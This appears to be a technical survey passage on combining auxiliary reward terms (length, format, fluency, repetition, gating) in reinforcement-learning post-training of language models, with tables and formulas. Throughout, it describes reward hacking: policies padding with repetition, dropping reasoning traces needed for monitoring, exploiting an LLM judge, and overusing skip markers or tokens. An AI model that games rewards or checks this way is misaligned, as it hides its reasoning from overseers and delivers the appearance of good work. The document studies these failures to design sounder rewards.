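The reward is attractive because it works for answers that no program can check, such as proofs. *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues, 2026) compared several versions on two 3-billion-parameter models. On competition mathematics with short answers, the log-probability reward did about as well as a correctness reward when the model always chose its most likely next token. The Llama model reached 43.3% with the log-probability reward and 42.7% with the correctness reward, and the Qwen model reached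 56.8% and 55.9%. When the models sampled tokens at random, the log-probability versions were 7 to 11 points worse. Traces got shorter early in training, then recovered.

On tasks with long answers, the traces almost disappeared. The table gives the average number of tokens per trace. About 5 tokens in each trace are formatting, so a count of 5 means no reasoning.

| Model and task | Before training | After training on log-probability |
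|---|---|---|
| Llama, proofs | 474 | 9 |
| Qwen, proofs | 226 | 5 |
| Llama, general instructions | 134 | 14 |
| Qwen, general instructions | 84 | 17 |

This reward has no length term. To find out why traces shrank, Kwiatkowski and colleagues generated 1,000 traces for each of 100 problems with the untrained model. Within a problem, longer traces tended to make the reference answer less probable. The model predicted a proof better straight after the question than after its own reasoning. Because training compares rollouts for the same problem, the reward favored shorter traces from the start.

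That explains the initial drop better than it explains why traces recovered on short-answer mathematics but not on proofs. One hypothesis is that a model can do some of its reasoning internally while it writes a long answer, but not while it writes a short one. The researchers say they have no complete explanation.

Rewarding the probability of the answer instead of its logarithm kept the traces on proofs at their original length, but only because the policy learned nothing. The probability of reproducing a whole proof word for word is so close to zero that every trace earned almost the same reward.

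Forcing the policy to keep its traces did not help either. A stronger KL penalty and a penalty for traces below a minimum length both prevented the collapse, but the reference answers then became less probable. Without a trace, the policy predicted those answers as well as a model fine-tuned on them directly. Dropping the trace is therefore not gaming if the developer only wants likely answers, since it serves that objective and saves tokens. But it is a serious loss for a developer who also needs the trace for monitoring, and the reward can't measure that loss.

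### A language model as the judge of fluency

A developer can ask a language model whether a trace reads normally instead of measuring the trace's probability. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) took this approach in *ProofVerifier*, where they trained models to decide whether a mathematical proof is correct. The reward depended only on the final verdict, and a model that guesses is right about half the time, so badly written traces often earned full reward.

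In the runs that collapsed, the researchers saw the model repeat phrases, interrupt itself, go around in loops or give a verdict with hardly any justification. Once these warning signs appeared, the output often degenerated within 5 to 10 training steps. Many of the signs are forms of repetition, which an average log-probability would have rewarded.

They used DeepSeek-V3.1 to detect such traces, with its extended reasoning switched off because the task is to check how the trace behaves, not whether the mathematics is right. The judge checks for repetition, irrelevant insertions, malformed comments and abrupt conclusions, and a flagged trace earns no reward even if the verdict is right. Making an acceptable trace more predictable does not increase its reward, so the judge does not create the steady pressure toward bland text that a log-probability reward does.

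Training stayed stable for more than 300 steps with the judge in place, and the accuracy of the 8-billion-parameter model rose from 71.6% to 76.8%. It is unclear how much of this came from the judge, because the researchers also changed how the loss weights long and short responses, and their main experiments tested only that change separately.

The judge's accuracy is also less certain than it looks. It flagged between 0.6% and 2.0% of traces in one stretch of training, and manual checks put its true-positive and true-negative rates at about 96% each. A 96% true-negative rate usually means that 4% of normal traces are wrongly flagged, but the judge flagged fewer traces than that in total. Yang and colleagues may instead mean that 96% of flagged traces were abnormal and 96% of unflagged traces were normal. In that case, the judge missed most of the abnormal traces. If it flagged 1% of all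 traces, about another 4% were abnormal and still eligible for a reward.

A judge is a neural network, so a policy can learn to exploit it, as DeepSeek-AI found with other learned rewards. Using the judge only to reject traces limits what the policy can gain, but the policy can still learn to write abnormal text that the judge accepts. The share of flagged traces would then fall, just as it would if the traces had improved. To tell the difference, people need to read a random sample of the traces the judge accepts, as well as those it flags.

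## What happens when several terms act together

Auxiliary terms that are harmless separately can do damage when a reward combines them. The small bonuses a response earns from each term can add up to more than the reward for a correct answer. Terms can also conflict, and the policy then learns a compromise that nobody intended.

### Three terms that favor the same guess

Suppose a reward gives 1 point for a right answer and up to half a point each for length, format and fluency. The length score falls from 1 for an empty response to 0 at 4,000 tokens. The format score is 1 if all the tags are present and 0 otherwise. The fluency score is the inverse of perplexity under a frozen reference model, so it also lies between 0 and 1. On a hard problem, a group of four rollouts might look like this:

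| Rollout | Correctness | Length | Format | Fluency | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right, 3,600 tokens, one tag missing | 1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1.30 |
| Bland wrong guess, 400 tokens | 0 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 | 1.40 |
| Wrong, 3,200 tokens | 0 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.90 |
| Wrong, 2,000 tokens, one tag missing | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.50 |

The guess has the highest total reward. The mean is 1.025 and the standard deviation about 0.36, so GRPO gives the guess an advantage of 1.05 and the right answer only 0.77. With a correctness reward alone, the guess would have had an advantage of −0.58 and the right answer 1.73. GRPO also divides each response's loss by its length, so each token of the guess counts about 12 times as much as each token of the right answer.

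The guess outscores the right answer only when all three terms are used together. Its advantage is 0.4 points on length, 0.5 on format and 0.2 on fluency, for a total of 1.1, which exceeds the 1 point the right answer earns for being correct. A developer who tested the terms singly or in pairs on this group would not have seen the problem.

For several terms, the break-even rule becomes

$$p_L - p_S < \sum_k w_k\,(b_{k,S} - b_{k,L})$$

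where $b_{k,S}$ and $b_{k,L}$ are the average scores of short and long answers on term $k$. A developer should therefore set a limit for the whole sum, and lower the existing weights when adding a term that favors the same responses.

Length, format and fluency rewards often favor the same responses. A short response has fewer chances to omit a tag, and stock phrases contain few surprising tokens. This overlap gives the terms more influence on the advantages than one would expect from their weights. If three weighted terms each have a standard deviation of 0.2, their sum has a standard deviation of about 0.35 when they vary independently and 0.6 when they are perfectly correlated.

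### Padding against a length penalty

A fluency reward based on average log-probability favors padding, as in the 200-token trace where repetition raised the average, and a length penalty discourages it. Each extra repeated token raises the average by less than the one before but adds the same penalty, so the policy gains by padding until the penalty for another token equals the fluency reward it adds.

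In that example the original trace averaged −0.5 per token and the repetition −0.05. If the trace has $\ell$ tokens after padding, its average is $-0.05 - 90/\ell$. With a weight $\gamma$ on fluency and a penalty of $\lambda$ per token, the best length is

$$\ell^* = \sqrt{\frac{90\,\gamma}{\lambda}}$$

At a penalty of 0.05 per thousand tokens and a fluency weight of 0.1, this is about 420 tokens, more than half of them repetition. At a fluency weight of 1, it is about 1,340 tokens. Padding increases the total reward unless the fluency weight is below about 0.02.

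A developer who plotted average length would see it level off at 420 tokens and might conclude that the penalty was working. Lowering $\gamma$ and $\lambda$ by the same factor would not help in groups where every answer is right, because only their ratio matters there.

### Adding and removing terms one at a time

The clearest ablation comes from *Making Slow Thinking Faster* by Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025). They measured step entropy, the model's average uncertainty about the tokens in one step of a trace. When they replaced the lowest-entropy 80% of steps with a skip marker, a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model kept its accuracy of 88.2% on MATH-500. They then fine-tuned the model on traces compressed this way and trained it further with GRPO to skip steps by itself.

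The reward gave 2 points for a right answer. It added 1 point if the ratio of skip markers to steps was at least 80%, or half a point if the ratio was at least 50%. It subtracted 1 point if the response had more than 100 markers, and another point if the response was over 3,500 tokens.

| Training | GSM8K accuracy | GSM8K tokens | MATH-500 accuracy | MATH-500 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.5% | 296 | 88.2% | 3,704 |
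| Fine-tuning only | 78.5% | 170 | 85.9% | 2,776 |
| Correctness + skip ratio | 75.9% | 557 | 51.0% | 4,083 |
| + limit on markers | 78.7% | 458 | 85.0% | 2,694 |
| + length penalty | 79.2% | 168 | 85.0% | 2,439 |

With only the first two terms, the model lost 37 points on MATH-500 and wrote more than before training. Li and colleagues attribute this to an excess of low-quality skip markers. A policy can raise the skip ratio either by leaving out steps or by adding markers. If each marker counts as a step, a trace with 20 written steps reaches a skip ratio of 80% once the policy adds 80 markers.

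The fine-tuned model's accuracy fell by 35 percentage points under this two-term reward, even though a wrong answer could never outscore a right one, because correctness earned 2 points and skipping at most 1. The drop in accuracy lowered the average reward by 0.70 points, less than the full point for a high skip ratio, so the total reward may well have risen as accuracy fell.

The limit on markers repaired nearly all the damage on MATH-500, and the length penalty then removed the extra tokens on GSM8K. But the complete reward left the model close to the fine-tuned one, with 12% fewer tokens on MATH-500 and slightly lower accuracy. The later terms corrected a fault in the skip-ratio reward, but the ablation doesn't show that this reward was worth including, partly because there is no run with only correctness and the length penalty.

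Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ATLAS*, removed terms from a complete reward instead. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that answers questions about images, to use five functional tokens. Each is a special word that stands for a visual operation, such as drawing a line or marking a region. The reward included terms for accuracy, format and the use of functional tokens in a correct response, with penalties for long responses and for too many functional tokens. The table gives average accuracy on BLINK, a benchmark of visual puzzles:

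| Training | BLINK accuracy |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 46.0% |
| All reward terms | 51.3% |
| Without the format reward | 50.0% |
| Without the length penalty | 49.2% |
| Without the overuse penalty | 47.0% |

Without the overuse penalty, the model lost most of its gains from reinforcement learning and wrote up to 18.7 functional tokens per response, compared with an average of 4.8 in the traces the paper describes as typical. Removing the length penalty made responses 43.8% longer but no more accurate. Each setting has only one result, so the two smaller drops could be due to chance.

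Guo and colleagues attribute the extra tokens to the usage bonus. But as they define it, a correct response earns the bonus with one functional token, so more tokens should not increase it. Another possible cause is their training method, which applies an additional update to functional tokens in proportion to the rollout's advantage. Responses that earn the bonus tend to have positive advantages, so this update would mostly make functional tokens more likely. Either way, restricting the bonus to correct answers did not prevent overuse.

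In *TRACE* (Kim and Yang, 2026), each combination of reward terms led to a different result. A classifier labels every sentence of a trace by its role in the argument, such as claim, evidence or expression of doubt. A structure score rewards sentences with clear roles and sensible transitions, such as evidence followed by a claim. In preliminary runs with this score alone, traces shrank to a single claim and minimal evidence. Much of the score is an average over sentences, so a policy can raise it by leaving out any sentence that might score badly.

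Adding a reward for more sentences stopped the shrinking, but the traces became well structured and factually irrelevant. A correctness reward with a weight of 2 mitigated both problems. Kim and Yang give no measurements for the two failures, but their main experiment tested the structure score properly, on a DeepSeek-R1 model with 1.5 billion parameters:

| Reward | GSM8K | ARC-Challenge |
|---|---|---|
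| Before training | 74.8% | 55.8% |
| Correctness + length | 77.9% | 57.9% |
| Correctness + length + structure | 84.7% | 59.9% |

The term that ruined the traces when used alone added almost 7 points on GSM8K when the reward also included correctness. Testing an auxiliary term alone can therefore underestimate its benefit, and can also miss damage like that in the four-rollout example. The form of the length reward may also have helped. It gives 0.5 for 5 sentences, 0.89 for 30 and 0.97 for 100, so a policy gains little by padding a trace that is already long.

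### The case for fewer terms

A bachelor's thesis by Pradipta, *Shaping Reasoning Through Rewards*, makes the case for simplicity. It trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on 1,000 GSM8K problems with three rewards and repeated each run five times:

| Reward terms | Accuracy | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness, format | 48.4% | 287 |
| Correctness, format, length, repetition | 22.8% | 412 |
| The same four, plus step markers | 29.9% | 385 |

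Three of the five runs with four reward terms collapsed into wordy responses with no content. The runs with two terms were stable, and 65% of their outputs used markers such as "Step 1", although neither term rewarded such markers. Pradipta concludes that additional terms pull the updates in conflicting directions, and that a simple reward lets useful habits emerge.

The behavior the terms rewarded explains the collapse better than the number of terms. The length term increased with length up to 500 tokens for both right and wrong answers. At its weight of 0.1, padding a wrong answer from 100 tokens to 500 added 0.072 to the reward. The repetition term was meant to prevent this, but because its weight was 0.05, even completely repetitive padding lost at most 0.05.

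A right answer still earned about 0.8 more than any wrong one in the same format. But when all six rollouts in a group are wrong, GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation cancels the effect of the small weights on the other reward terms, and a padded rollout can get the largest advantage. If a model solves 20% of its problems, about a quarter of its groups contain only wrong answers.

Other details weaken the conclusion. Accuracy was higher with five terms than with four, although the results varied widely between runs. The learning rate was 50 times the one Kim and Yang used on a model of the same size, which may have made collapse more likely. Outputs with step markers were reportedly right about half the time under every reward. This doesn't fit the five-term result, where nearly all outputs had markers but only 29.9% were right.

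### Faults that an extra term repaired

A reward with few terms can also fail. In *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025), the reward depended only on whether the final label was right. Explanations shrank from about 250 words to fewer than 50, and many responses became an empty phrase followed by True or False. A reward for the label alone won't produce an explanation for moderators who need to see why the model flagged a post.

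A length penalty can bring a flawed correctness reward closer to what the developer wants to measure. *AffectGPT-RL* (2026) trained a model to name the emotions in a video and scored it by matching its words with reference labels. The metric ignored synonyms, so naming more emotions improved the chance of a match with little risk to the score, and the model produced long lists. The researchers then multiplied the accuracy score by a penalty based on the number of emotion words in the answer and in the reference.

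In *AdaThink-Med*, Rui, Chen and colleagues (2025) needed an extra term to make length rewards usable on medical questions. They first tried the length reward from *Kimi k1.5* and another, ShortBetter, that favors the length of the shortest correct rollout. Length and accuracy fell sharply together under both rewards, a pattern Lee and colleagues call reward collapse. Rui and colleagues suspected that the answer options made guessing too easy, but the collapse also occurred with open-ended questions. The collapsed models no longer followed instructions.

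The replacement reward from Rui and colleagues favors short answers only when the question is easy and the answer is right. On hard questions, longer wrong answers earn more. Training with this reward was stable, and Llama-3.1-8B's answers shrank from 410 tokens to 64 while its accuracy fell by 1.1 points. The benefit was mainly in length, since they report 55.9% accuracy for ShortBetter on the same model and 55.6% for their replacement. The ShortBetter score presumably comes from a checkpoint before the collapse.

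An extra term is therefore worth keeping if a run without it shows a particular fault, a run with it does not, and no simpler change to the other terms would have fixed the fault. The step-entropy ablation does not test the last condition.

### The cycle of patching

Developers often add terms to stop an exploit that an earlier term encouraged. *Gazal-R1* (Adly, Samy and Fawzy, 2025) describes several rounds of this in the training of a medical model with 32 billion parameters. The developers first used *DAPO*'s soft penalty for overlong responses. Average length fell from 1,428 tokens to 245 and then recovered to 465, but some responses were badly written and seemed to contain invented facts. They switched to a reward that favors shorter responses when the answer is right and longer ones when it is wrong. The model then began repeating phrases to lengthen its responses, so they added a repetition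 penalty.

Repetition penalties of this kind divide the number of distinct three-word sequences by the total number of such sequences. A sentence of ten different words written five times contains 48 sequences, of which only 10 are distinct, so its ratio is 0.21. The same idea expressed in new words five times would score close to 1. The penalty can therefore lead a policy to paraphrase instead of copying, without removing the incentive to pad. It also lowers the score of a derivation that copies an equation from line to line for good reason.

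Minimum-length rules have a similar weakness. A policy could meet the 100-character minimum that Wu and colleagues set by restating the question. The rule may still have helped. When they removed the whole format reward, including this rule, their models often skipped steps, added irrelevant text or repeated themselves, especially with the smallest model and in languages such as Thai and Swahili.

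*Chart-RVR* (2025), on models that answer questions about charts, rewarded longer traces directly. In some runs the policy filled the extra space with line breaks or other unrelated characters, and training could collapse and never recover. To prevent this, the researchers gave half the reward from 100 tokens and the full reward only above a higher threshold, so that traces would lengthen gradually. They also gave zero reward for more than five line breaks in a row. This second rule blocks only consecutive line breaks, so a policy could get around it by putting another character between them.

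A policy can also avoid a term by moving text to where the term does not apply. *Thinking-Based Non-Thinking* (2026) studies models that choose whether to reason before they answer. A reward from earlier work gives a correct answer 2 points without reasoning and 1 with it, and a wrong answer −1 without reasoning and 0 with it. When models were trained with this reward and without the paper's own safeguards, the supposedly direct answers grew much longer and often contained reasoning.

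If a policy moves the same reasoning into the answer, its accuracy $p$ stays the same, but its expected reward changes from $p$ to $2p - (1-p) = 3p - 1$, which is higher whenever $p$ is above 50%. The move saves no tokens, and token use on AIME 2024 did not fall.

### Checking whether a patch has opened a new exploit

Developers can predict some failures with arithmetic before training. They can compare the most that an exploit could gain with the most that the patch could take away, which would have shown that the repetition term in Pradipta's reward was too weak. They can also write a few low-effort responses that just satisfy the new rule, such as 100 characters of restated question, and score them with the complete reward. If one of them outscores an honest attempt, the policy will probably learn to produce responses like it.

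During training, responses may cluster at the patch's threshold. If many traces are just over 100 characters long, or contain just under 100 skip markers, the policy is probably doing just enough to satisfy the rule. A more reliable test is to continue training from the same checkpoint with and without the patch. If the old exploit disappears and correctness improves, the patch is working. If the old exploit disappears but correctness stays flat while another auxiliary term rises, the developer should read the responses that gained most on that term.

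Strange output after a patch can be a sign of training instability rather than a new exploit. Around step 526, *Gazal-R1* began putting double asterisks around nearly every word and adding meaningless phrases. Adly and colleagues call this training instability, and their curves support that explanation, because several rewards dropped at once, most clearly the repetition term. An exploit would have raised at least one of them. The model recovered with further training, so another patch at that point would have added a reward term when there was no exploit to fix.

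## Combining the terms so that correctness comes first

Besides patching exploits one at a time, a developer can change how the reward combines its terms, so that an auxiliary term is worth little unless the policy solves the problem. The table lists six ways to do this, and developers often use several together. In the table, $c$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, $s$ is an auxiliary score between 0 and 1, such as a brevity score, and $w$ is the weight on $s$.

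| Method | Reward or advantage |
|---|---|
| Lower weight | $c + ws$ with a small $w$ |
| Hard gate | $c\,(1 + ws)$ |
| Smooth gate | $q + g(q)\,ws$, where $q$ is a graded quality score and $g$ rises with it |
| All conditions at once | $\min(c, s)$ |
| Scheduled weight | $c + w(t)\,s$, where $t$ is the training step |
| Decoupled normalization | $A_c + wA_s$, with each term rescaled in its group first |

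### Lower weights

Lowering $w$ is the simplest change. It keeps the auxiliary term active on wrong answers, which can help a policy that is still learning a format. But by the break-even rule for sums, even a weight of 0.25 doesn't protect problems that the policy solves less than 25% of the time. GRPO's rescaling also cancels any weight when a group's answers are all right or all wrong.

*Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* added a length term to the task reward at several weights, and the task reward declined at every one of them as responses rapidly shrank. The researchers also tried the length rule from *Kimi k1.5*, but training collapsed, which they attributed to the lack of a gate. That rule does withhold the bonus from short wrong answers, but it still deducts up to half a point from long wrong ones, so among wrong answers the shortest scores highest.

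### Paying only for correct answers

A gated reward pays the auxiliary term only when the answer is right:

$$R = c\,(1 + ws)$$

A wrong answer earns 0 and a right one earns at least 1, so no wrong answer can outscore a right one, whatever the weights on the other terms. *Think Right* (2025) applies this rule to its length reward. It also gives a soft bonus to rollouts longer than the median, because simply favoring shorter ones had sharply reduced both length and accuracy in an early experiment.

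The gate does not guarantee that accuracy holds up, because the policy can trade some right answers for a bonus on the rest. Suppose long answers are right with probability $p_L$ and never earn the bonus, while short ones are right with probability $p_S$ and earn it whenever they are right. Shortening then raises the average reward whenever

$$p_S\,(1 + w) > p_L$$

If long answers are right 80% of the time, shortening pays under these conditions:

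| Weight | Sum | Gated reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | At any short-answer accuracy | Short answers more than 40% right |
| 0.25 | Short answers more than 55% right | Short answers more than 64% right |

With a weight of 1, the gated reward still favors a policy that solves little more than half as many problems as the original. The gate makes the tolerated loss in accuracy a fixed fraction of the original accuracy, $w/(1+w)$, which is half at a weight of 1 and a fifth at 0.25. A developer willing to lose at most 5% of correct answers needs a weight of about 0.05.

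A proportional limit protects hard problems best. In the earlier example of a training set with easy and hard halves, a summed reward with a length weight of 0.25 lowered accuracy from 55% to 46.5%. With a gate, accuracy falls only to 54%, because shortening still raises the expected reward on the easy half (0.93 × 1.25 is more than 0.95) but not on the hard half, where short answers get no reward.

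The rule also applies to gated penalties. Deducting a share $\alpha$ of the reward for long correct answers has the same effect as a bonus with weight $\alpha/(1-\alpha)$, so a 20% deduction corresponds to a weight of 0.25. If wrong answers earn −1 instead of 0, the effective weight halves, because giving a wrong answer instead of a correct one lowers the reward by twice as much.

Some gated rewards tolerate much larger losses than their designers probably intended. *StructReward* (2026), on models that reason about images and text, uses

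$$R = 0.10\,R_{\text{fmt}} + 0.25\,c + 0.75\,c\,R_{\text{rule}}\,(1 + 0.15\,R_{\text{cons}})$$

where $R_{\text{fmt}}$ scores the format, $R_{\text{rule}}$ the overlap with reference steps, and $R_{\text{cons}}$ whether the last step agrees with the stated answer. A wrong answer can earn at most 0.10. But apart from format, a right answer with all the reference steps earns 1.11 and a right answer with none of them earns 0.25. Imitating the reference steps would therefore raise the average reward even if it cost the policy three quarters of its right answers.

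The policy may not have to trade accuracy for brevity, since shorter answers are often just as accurate. In the most accurate setting that Han and colleagues tried, the shortest right answer in a group could earn about 2.2 times as much as the longest, so a policy could lose more than half of its right answers without losing reward if the rest were short enough. Average accuracy nevertheless rose by 4.4 points. Their method also cuts some traces off during training and prompts the model to answer at once, which produces short answers that are still right. When they cut a 7-billion-parameter model's traces to the first 75%, it still solved over 90% of the MATH-500 problems it had solved before.

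### What gating did in the GDPO experiments

In *GDPO*, Liu and colleagues first lowered the weight on the length reward, but this failed to make correctness the priority. They then added a gate that gave the length reward only to correct answers within 4,000 tokens. The table shows the gate's effect on DeepSeek-R1-7B under GRPO and under their own method, GDPO, which rescales each reward separately. The last column is an unweighted average over five mathematics tests.

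| Training | AIME accuracy | AIME responses over the limit | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.4% | 85.6% | 68.0% |
| GRPO, plain length reward | 50.2% | 2.1% | 68.3% |
| GRPO, gated | 53.3% | 29.2% | 68.3% |
| GDPO, plain length reward | 53.1% | 0.2% | 68.9% |
| GDPO, gated | 57.7% | 12.3% | 70.3% |

With either method, the gate raised AIME accuracy and let more responses run past the limit. The break-even rule predicts both effects for hard problems, where the gate removes the reward for a short guess. Under GRPO, though, accuracy fell by about a point on three of the other tests, so average accuracy did not change. Only gating combined with separate rescaling clearly improved on the original model. The 4.6-point AIME gain under GDPO amounts to solving one or two more of the test's 30 problems.

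Gating also made the weight easier to tune. As Liu and colleagues lowered it from 1 to 0.25, the share of responses over the limit rose steadily on both MATH and AIME. Without the gate, weights from 1 to 0.5 gave nearly the same result. Under a gate, a weight of 1 allows a proportional loss in accuracy of up to 50%, and a weight of 0.25 allows up to 20%. The losses on some AIME problems probably fall between those limits.

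Their programming experiments show that an ungated term can reduce correctness. The first version of the reward gave credit for the share of tests passed, and for brevity only if the program passed them all. The second added a full point for any program that ran without errors, even if it passed no tests and did nothing useful. Under GDPO, adding this point reduced the share of programs with errors on all four benchmarks, from 13.2% to 2.5% on CodeContests. But the share of tests passed also fell on all four, from 63.4% to 62.0% on average.

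### Gated penalties that still lowered accuracy

A gate cannot correct a badly scaled length term. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* compared several rewards on a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model after 800 training steps. The relative penalty below is Arora and Zanette's, which applies only to correct answers.

| Training | AIME 2024 accuracy | AIME 2024 tokens | MATH-500 accuracy | MATH-500 tokens |
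|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 41.0% | 12,885 | 87.2% | 5,788 |
| Relative penalty, strength 0.2 | 41.3% | 10,412 | 60.5% | 1,265 |
| Relative penalty, strength 0.01 | 41.4% | 9,544 | 76.0% | 1,349 |
| Truncation at 4K tokens | 32.5% | 3,419 | 86.5% | 1,438 |
| Truncation at 8K tokens | 34.8% | 6,684 | 87.6% | 2,918 |
| GR³ | 44.0% | 8,760 | 88.7% | 2,405 |

The gated relative penalty did not lower the score on AIME but lowered it by nearly 27 points on the easier test. One response to a problem about rotating a complex number consisted of a single garbled line of working and a wrong answer. The paper attributes the drop to the penalty's division by the standard deviation of length. On an easy problem, right answers have similar lengths, so a few extra tokens count as a large deviation.

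The cancellation of weights in all-right groups would do similar damage, and it would explain why a penalty 20 times weaker still cost 11 points. GR³, the paper's own method, avoids both problems. It compares length with the group's mean length $\bar{\ell}$,

$$R = R_{\text{task}} \cdot \frac{1}{1 + \alpha\,\ell/\bar{\ell}}$$

and it leaves out groups in which every answer earns the maximum. For rewards of 0 or 1, multiplying is mathematically the same as gating, as the paper shows. GR³'s advantage over the relative penalty must therefore come from the length formula and the filter, not from a different kind of gate.

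Gating also leaves some right answers with negative advantages. *DRPO* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with three right answers of 2,000, 2,500 and 4,000 tokens and three wrong ones. Under Arora and Zanette's penalty, the right answers receive rewards of 0.73, 0.60 and 0.20. The longest one falls below the average of all six, 0.26, so its advantage drops from 1 to −0.17. Li and colleagues see this as the main reason that length penalties reduce accuracy, and their method compares right answers only with one another. On GSM8K, it shortened a 1.5-billion-parameter model's responses by 77% with a 1.1% loss in performance. The closest competing method shortened them by 68% with a 4.3% loss.

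The example depends on a severe penalty, which removes 80% of the longest correct answer's reward. With GR³'s formula and $\alpha$ at 0.33, the same answer would get a reward of 0.70 and still have an advantage of about 0.8. But when every answer in the group is correct, the longest always scores below the average, however weak the penalty is.

The GR³ researchers therefore settled for protecting a right answer of average length. In a short trial run, they measured how often such an answer kept a non-negative advantage at each value of $\alpha$. They then chose the largest value at which this happened in at least 99.9% of cases, which was 0.33 for mathematics. Other developers could set a gated weight in the same way.

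### Smooth gates for graded scores

A hard gate requires answers to be definitely right or wrong. When quality is a matter of degree, as with partial credit or a judge's rating, the developer has to choose a threshold, and the reward for a long answer then drops when its rating crosses that threshold. For example, if a length penalty of 0.2 applies only to answers rated above 0.7, a long answer rated 0.75 receives a reward of 0.55, which is less than an answer rated 0.69 receives.

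The GR³ experiments included chat models, for which a reward model supplied graded scores. Every threshold tested led to a lower task reward than plain GRPO and to responses shorter than the original model's. Multiplying the score by the length factor worked better. Qwen3-8B trained this way scored 92.8 on the chat benchmark Arena-Hard-Auto with 1,178 tokens per response, compared with 90.6 and 2,343 tokens under GRPO.

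Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *AURAL*, use a smooth gate for a speech model that reasons in internal states instead of words. Without two small penalties for failing to stop properly, the reward is

$$R = q\left[1 + 0.5\left(1 - \frac{L - 1}{63}\right)\right]$$

where $q$ is the answer's quality from 0 to 1 and $L$ is the number of reasoning steps, up to 64. Stopping early with a worthless answer earns nothing. The shortest trace earns 1.5 times as much as the longest at equal quality, so the reward tolerates a loss of up to a third in quality. The trained model used more steps on harder questions, and performed about as well as a version trained to reason in words.

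When a reward is the product of two scores, a response must do well on both to earn a high reward. *Right in the Right Way* (2026) multiplies a checker's verdict by the score of a discriminator, a model that judges how closely a response resembles human demonstrations. On a bug-fixing task, the product and the sum gave similar results. On another coding task, cheating the checker was easy for the policy to learn but also easy for the discriminator to detect. The sum still rewarded cheating there, while the product reduced the reward for it to zero.

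The product is useful when the checker is the weaker of the two scores. When the auxiliary score is weaker, a bad style rating can reduce a right answer's reward to zero. The form $c\,(1 + ws)$ avoids this because a right answer always earns at least 1.

### A search agent that exploited a sum

*Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training: What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026) describes a run in which reward and accuracy moved in opposite directions. The policy was a 4-billion-parameter model that answered questions by searching Wikipedia. Its main reward was F1, a score from 0 to 1 for the word overlap between its answer and the reference answer. It also received a bonus for grounding, meaning that the answer's words appeared in the retrieved passages, and penalties for the number of searches, repeated queries and malformed tool calls.

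After 500 steps, the model's answers matched the reference exactly on about 26.8% of test questions. By step 1,000, the training reward had risen to about 0.50 and the grounding score to 88%, but exact match had fallen to 19.9%. The model was making about one search per question. At step 1,302, the run collapsed into overlong responses. Verma doubled the maximum length, but the run collapsed again at step 1,416.

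Verma concluded that changing the weights would only move the exploit, and replaced the sum with a smooth gate:

$$R = F_1 + F_1\,\sigma(F_1)\cdot R_{\text{aux}}$$

Here $R_{\text{aux}}$ is the grounding bonus minus the three penalties, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function. The factor $F_1\,\sigma(F_1)$ is 0 when $F_1$ is 0, 0.31 when $F_1$ is 0.5 and 0.73 when $F_1$ is 1. Verma reports that the exploitation stopped.

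Here too, the gate limits how much correctness a policy can trade for auxiliary reward, but does not eliminate the trade. If $R_{\text{aux}}$ can reach 1, an answer with an F1 of 0.61 and perfect search behavior scores as much as a perfect answer with an $R_{\text{aux}}$ of zero. The formula also applies the penalties only when the gate is open, so a policy that gets the answer wrong is not penalized for repeated searches or malformed calls.

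The practical benefit of a smooth gate is that a partly right answer receives part of the bonus. Verma also prefers it because it keeps the reward differentiable, but this doesn't matter in GRPO, which uses only the reward's value for each rollout. If the correctness score can only be 0 or 1, this formula is a hard gate with a fixed multiplier of 0.73.

The later experiments support gating, though less strongly than the first collapse suggests. A version with an ungated sum did worse than the gated one but did not collapse, so the sum alone can't explain the first collapse. A policy trained on F1 alone, without the auxiliary terms, made many needless searches, and its training collapsed too. The accuracy figures are also uncertain, because two evaluations of the best version, each with 500 questions per dataset, gave averages of about 30.8% and 23.1%, a gap as large as the fall that revealed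 the exploit.

### When almost nothing is correct

On hard tasks, a gated term rarely affects training. To favor a short right answer over a long one, GRPO needs two right answers in the same group. If only one of 16 rollouts earns any reward, its advantage is 3.87 whether it is short or long, because the division by the standard deviation removes the size of the bonus. The chance of getting two right answers falls quickly with the success rate:

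| Success rate | Groups of 16 with at least two right answers |
|---|---|
| 30% | 97% |
| 5% | 19% |
| 1% | 1% |

This is mostly harmless for a length term, since few developers want shorter answers to problems that the model can't yet solve. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes GRPO-λ, a method that deliberately applies a length penalty only to the prompts with the highest shares of correct answers, because length penalties often made accuracy collapse early in training.

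The loss matters more for a term that helps the policy reach its first success. A gated format bonus doesn't help a model that can't yet write a valid tool call. Verma warns that a gate can prevent learning in this situation, and proposes three groups of terms for agents that work through websites. Penalties for invalid or unsafe actions and for loops always apply. Progress rewards apply only when a program confirms a real change, such as the correct value in a form field. Efficiency rewards apply only after confirmed progress or success.

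Always-on terms bring back part of the original problem. When every rollout in a group fails, only these terms make the rewards differ, and GRPO turns those differences into full-sized advantages however small the terms' weight. They should therefore check only things that are as easy to get right in an honest attempt as in a guess, such as the tags that Lu and colleagues rewarded.

If a policy almost never succeeds, the developer can fine-tune it on worked examples, start with easier problems or give partial credit, and add the gated terms later.

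### Requiring every condition at once

The strictest combination pays only when a response meets every condition. *KuaiRP Series Role-playing Models Technical Report* (2026) uses it for game characters, with the reward

$$R = \min(R_{\text{format}}, R_{\text{length}}, R_{\text{diversity}})$$

A reply must follow the markup rules, contain between 1 and 100 characters of speech, and not closely repeat an earlier sentence. Each condition is scored 0 or 1. The developer has no weights to choose, and meeting one condition can't make up for failing another.

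This reward prevents only the failures that its conditions cover. The diversity check ignores sentences of fewer than five characters and gives full marks if nothing is left to compare, so a character that said "OK" at every turn would earn the maximum reward. For a reasoning model, correctness would be one of the conditions, which would rule out such empty replies.

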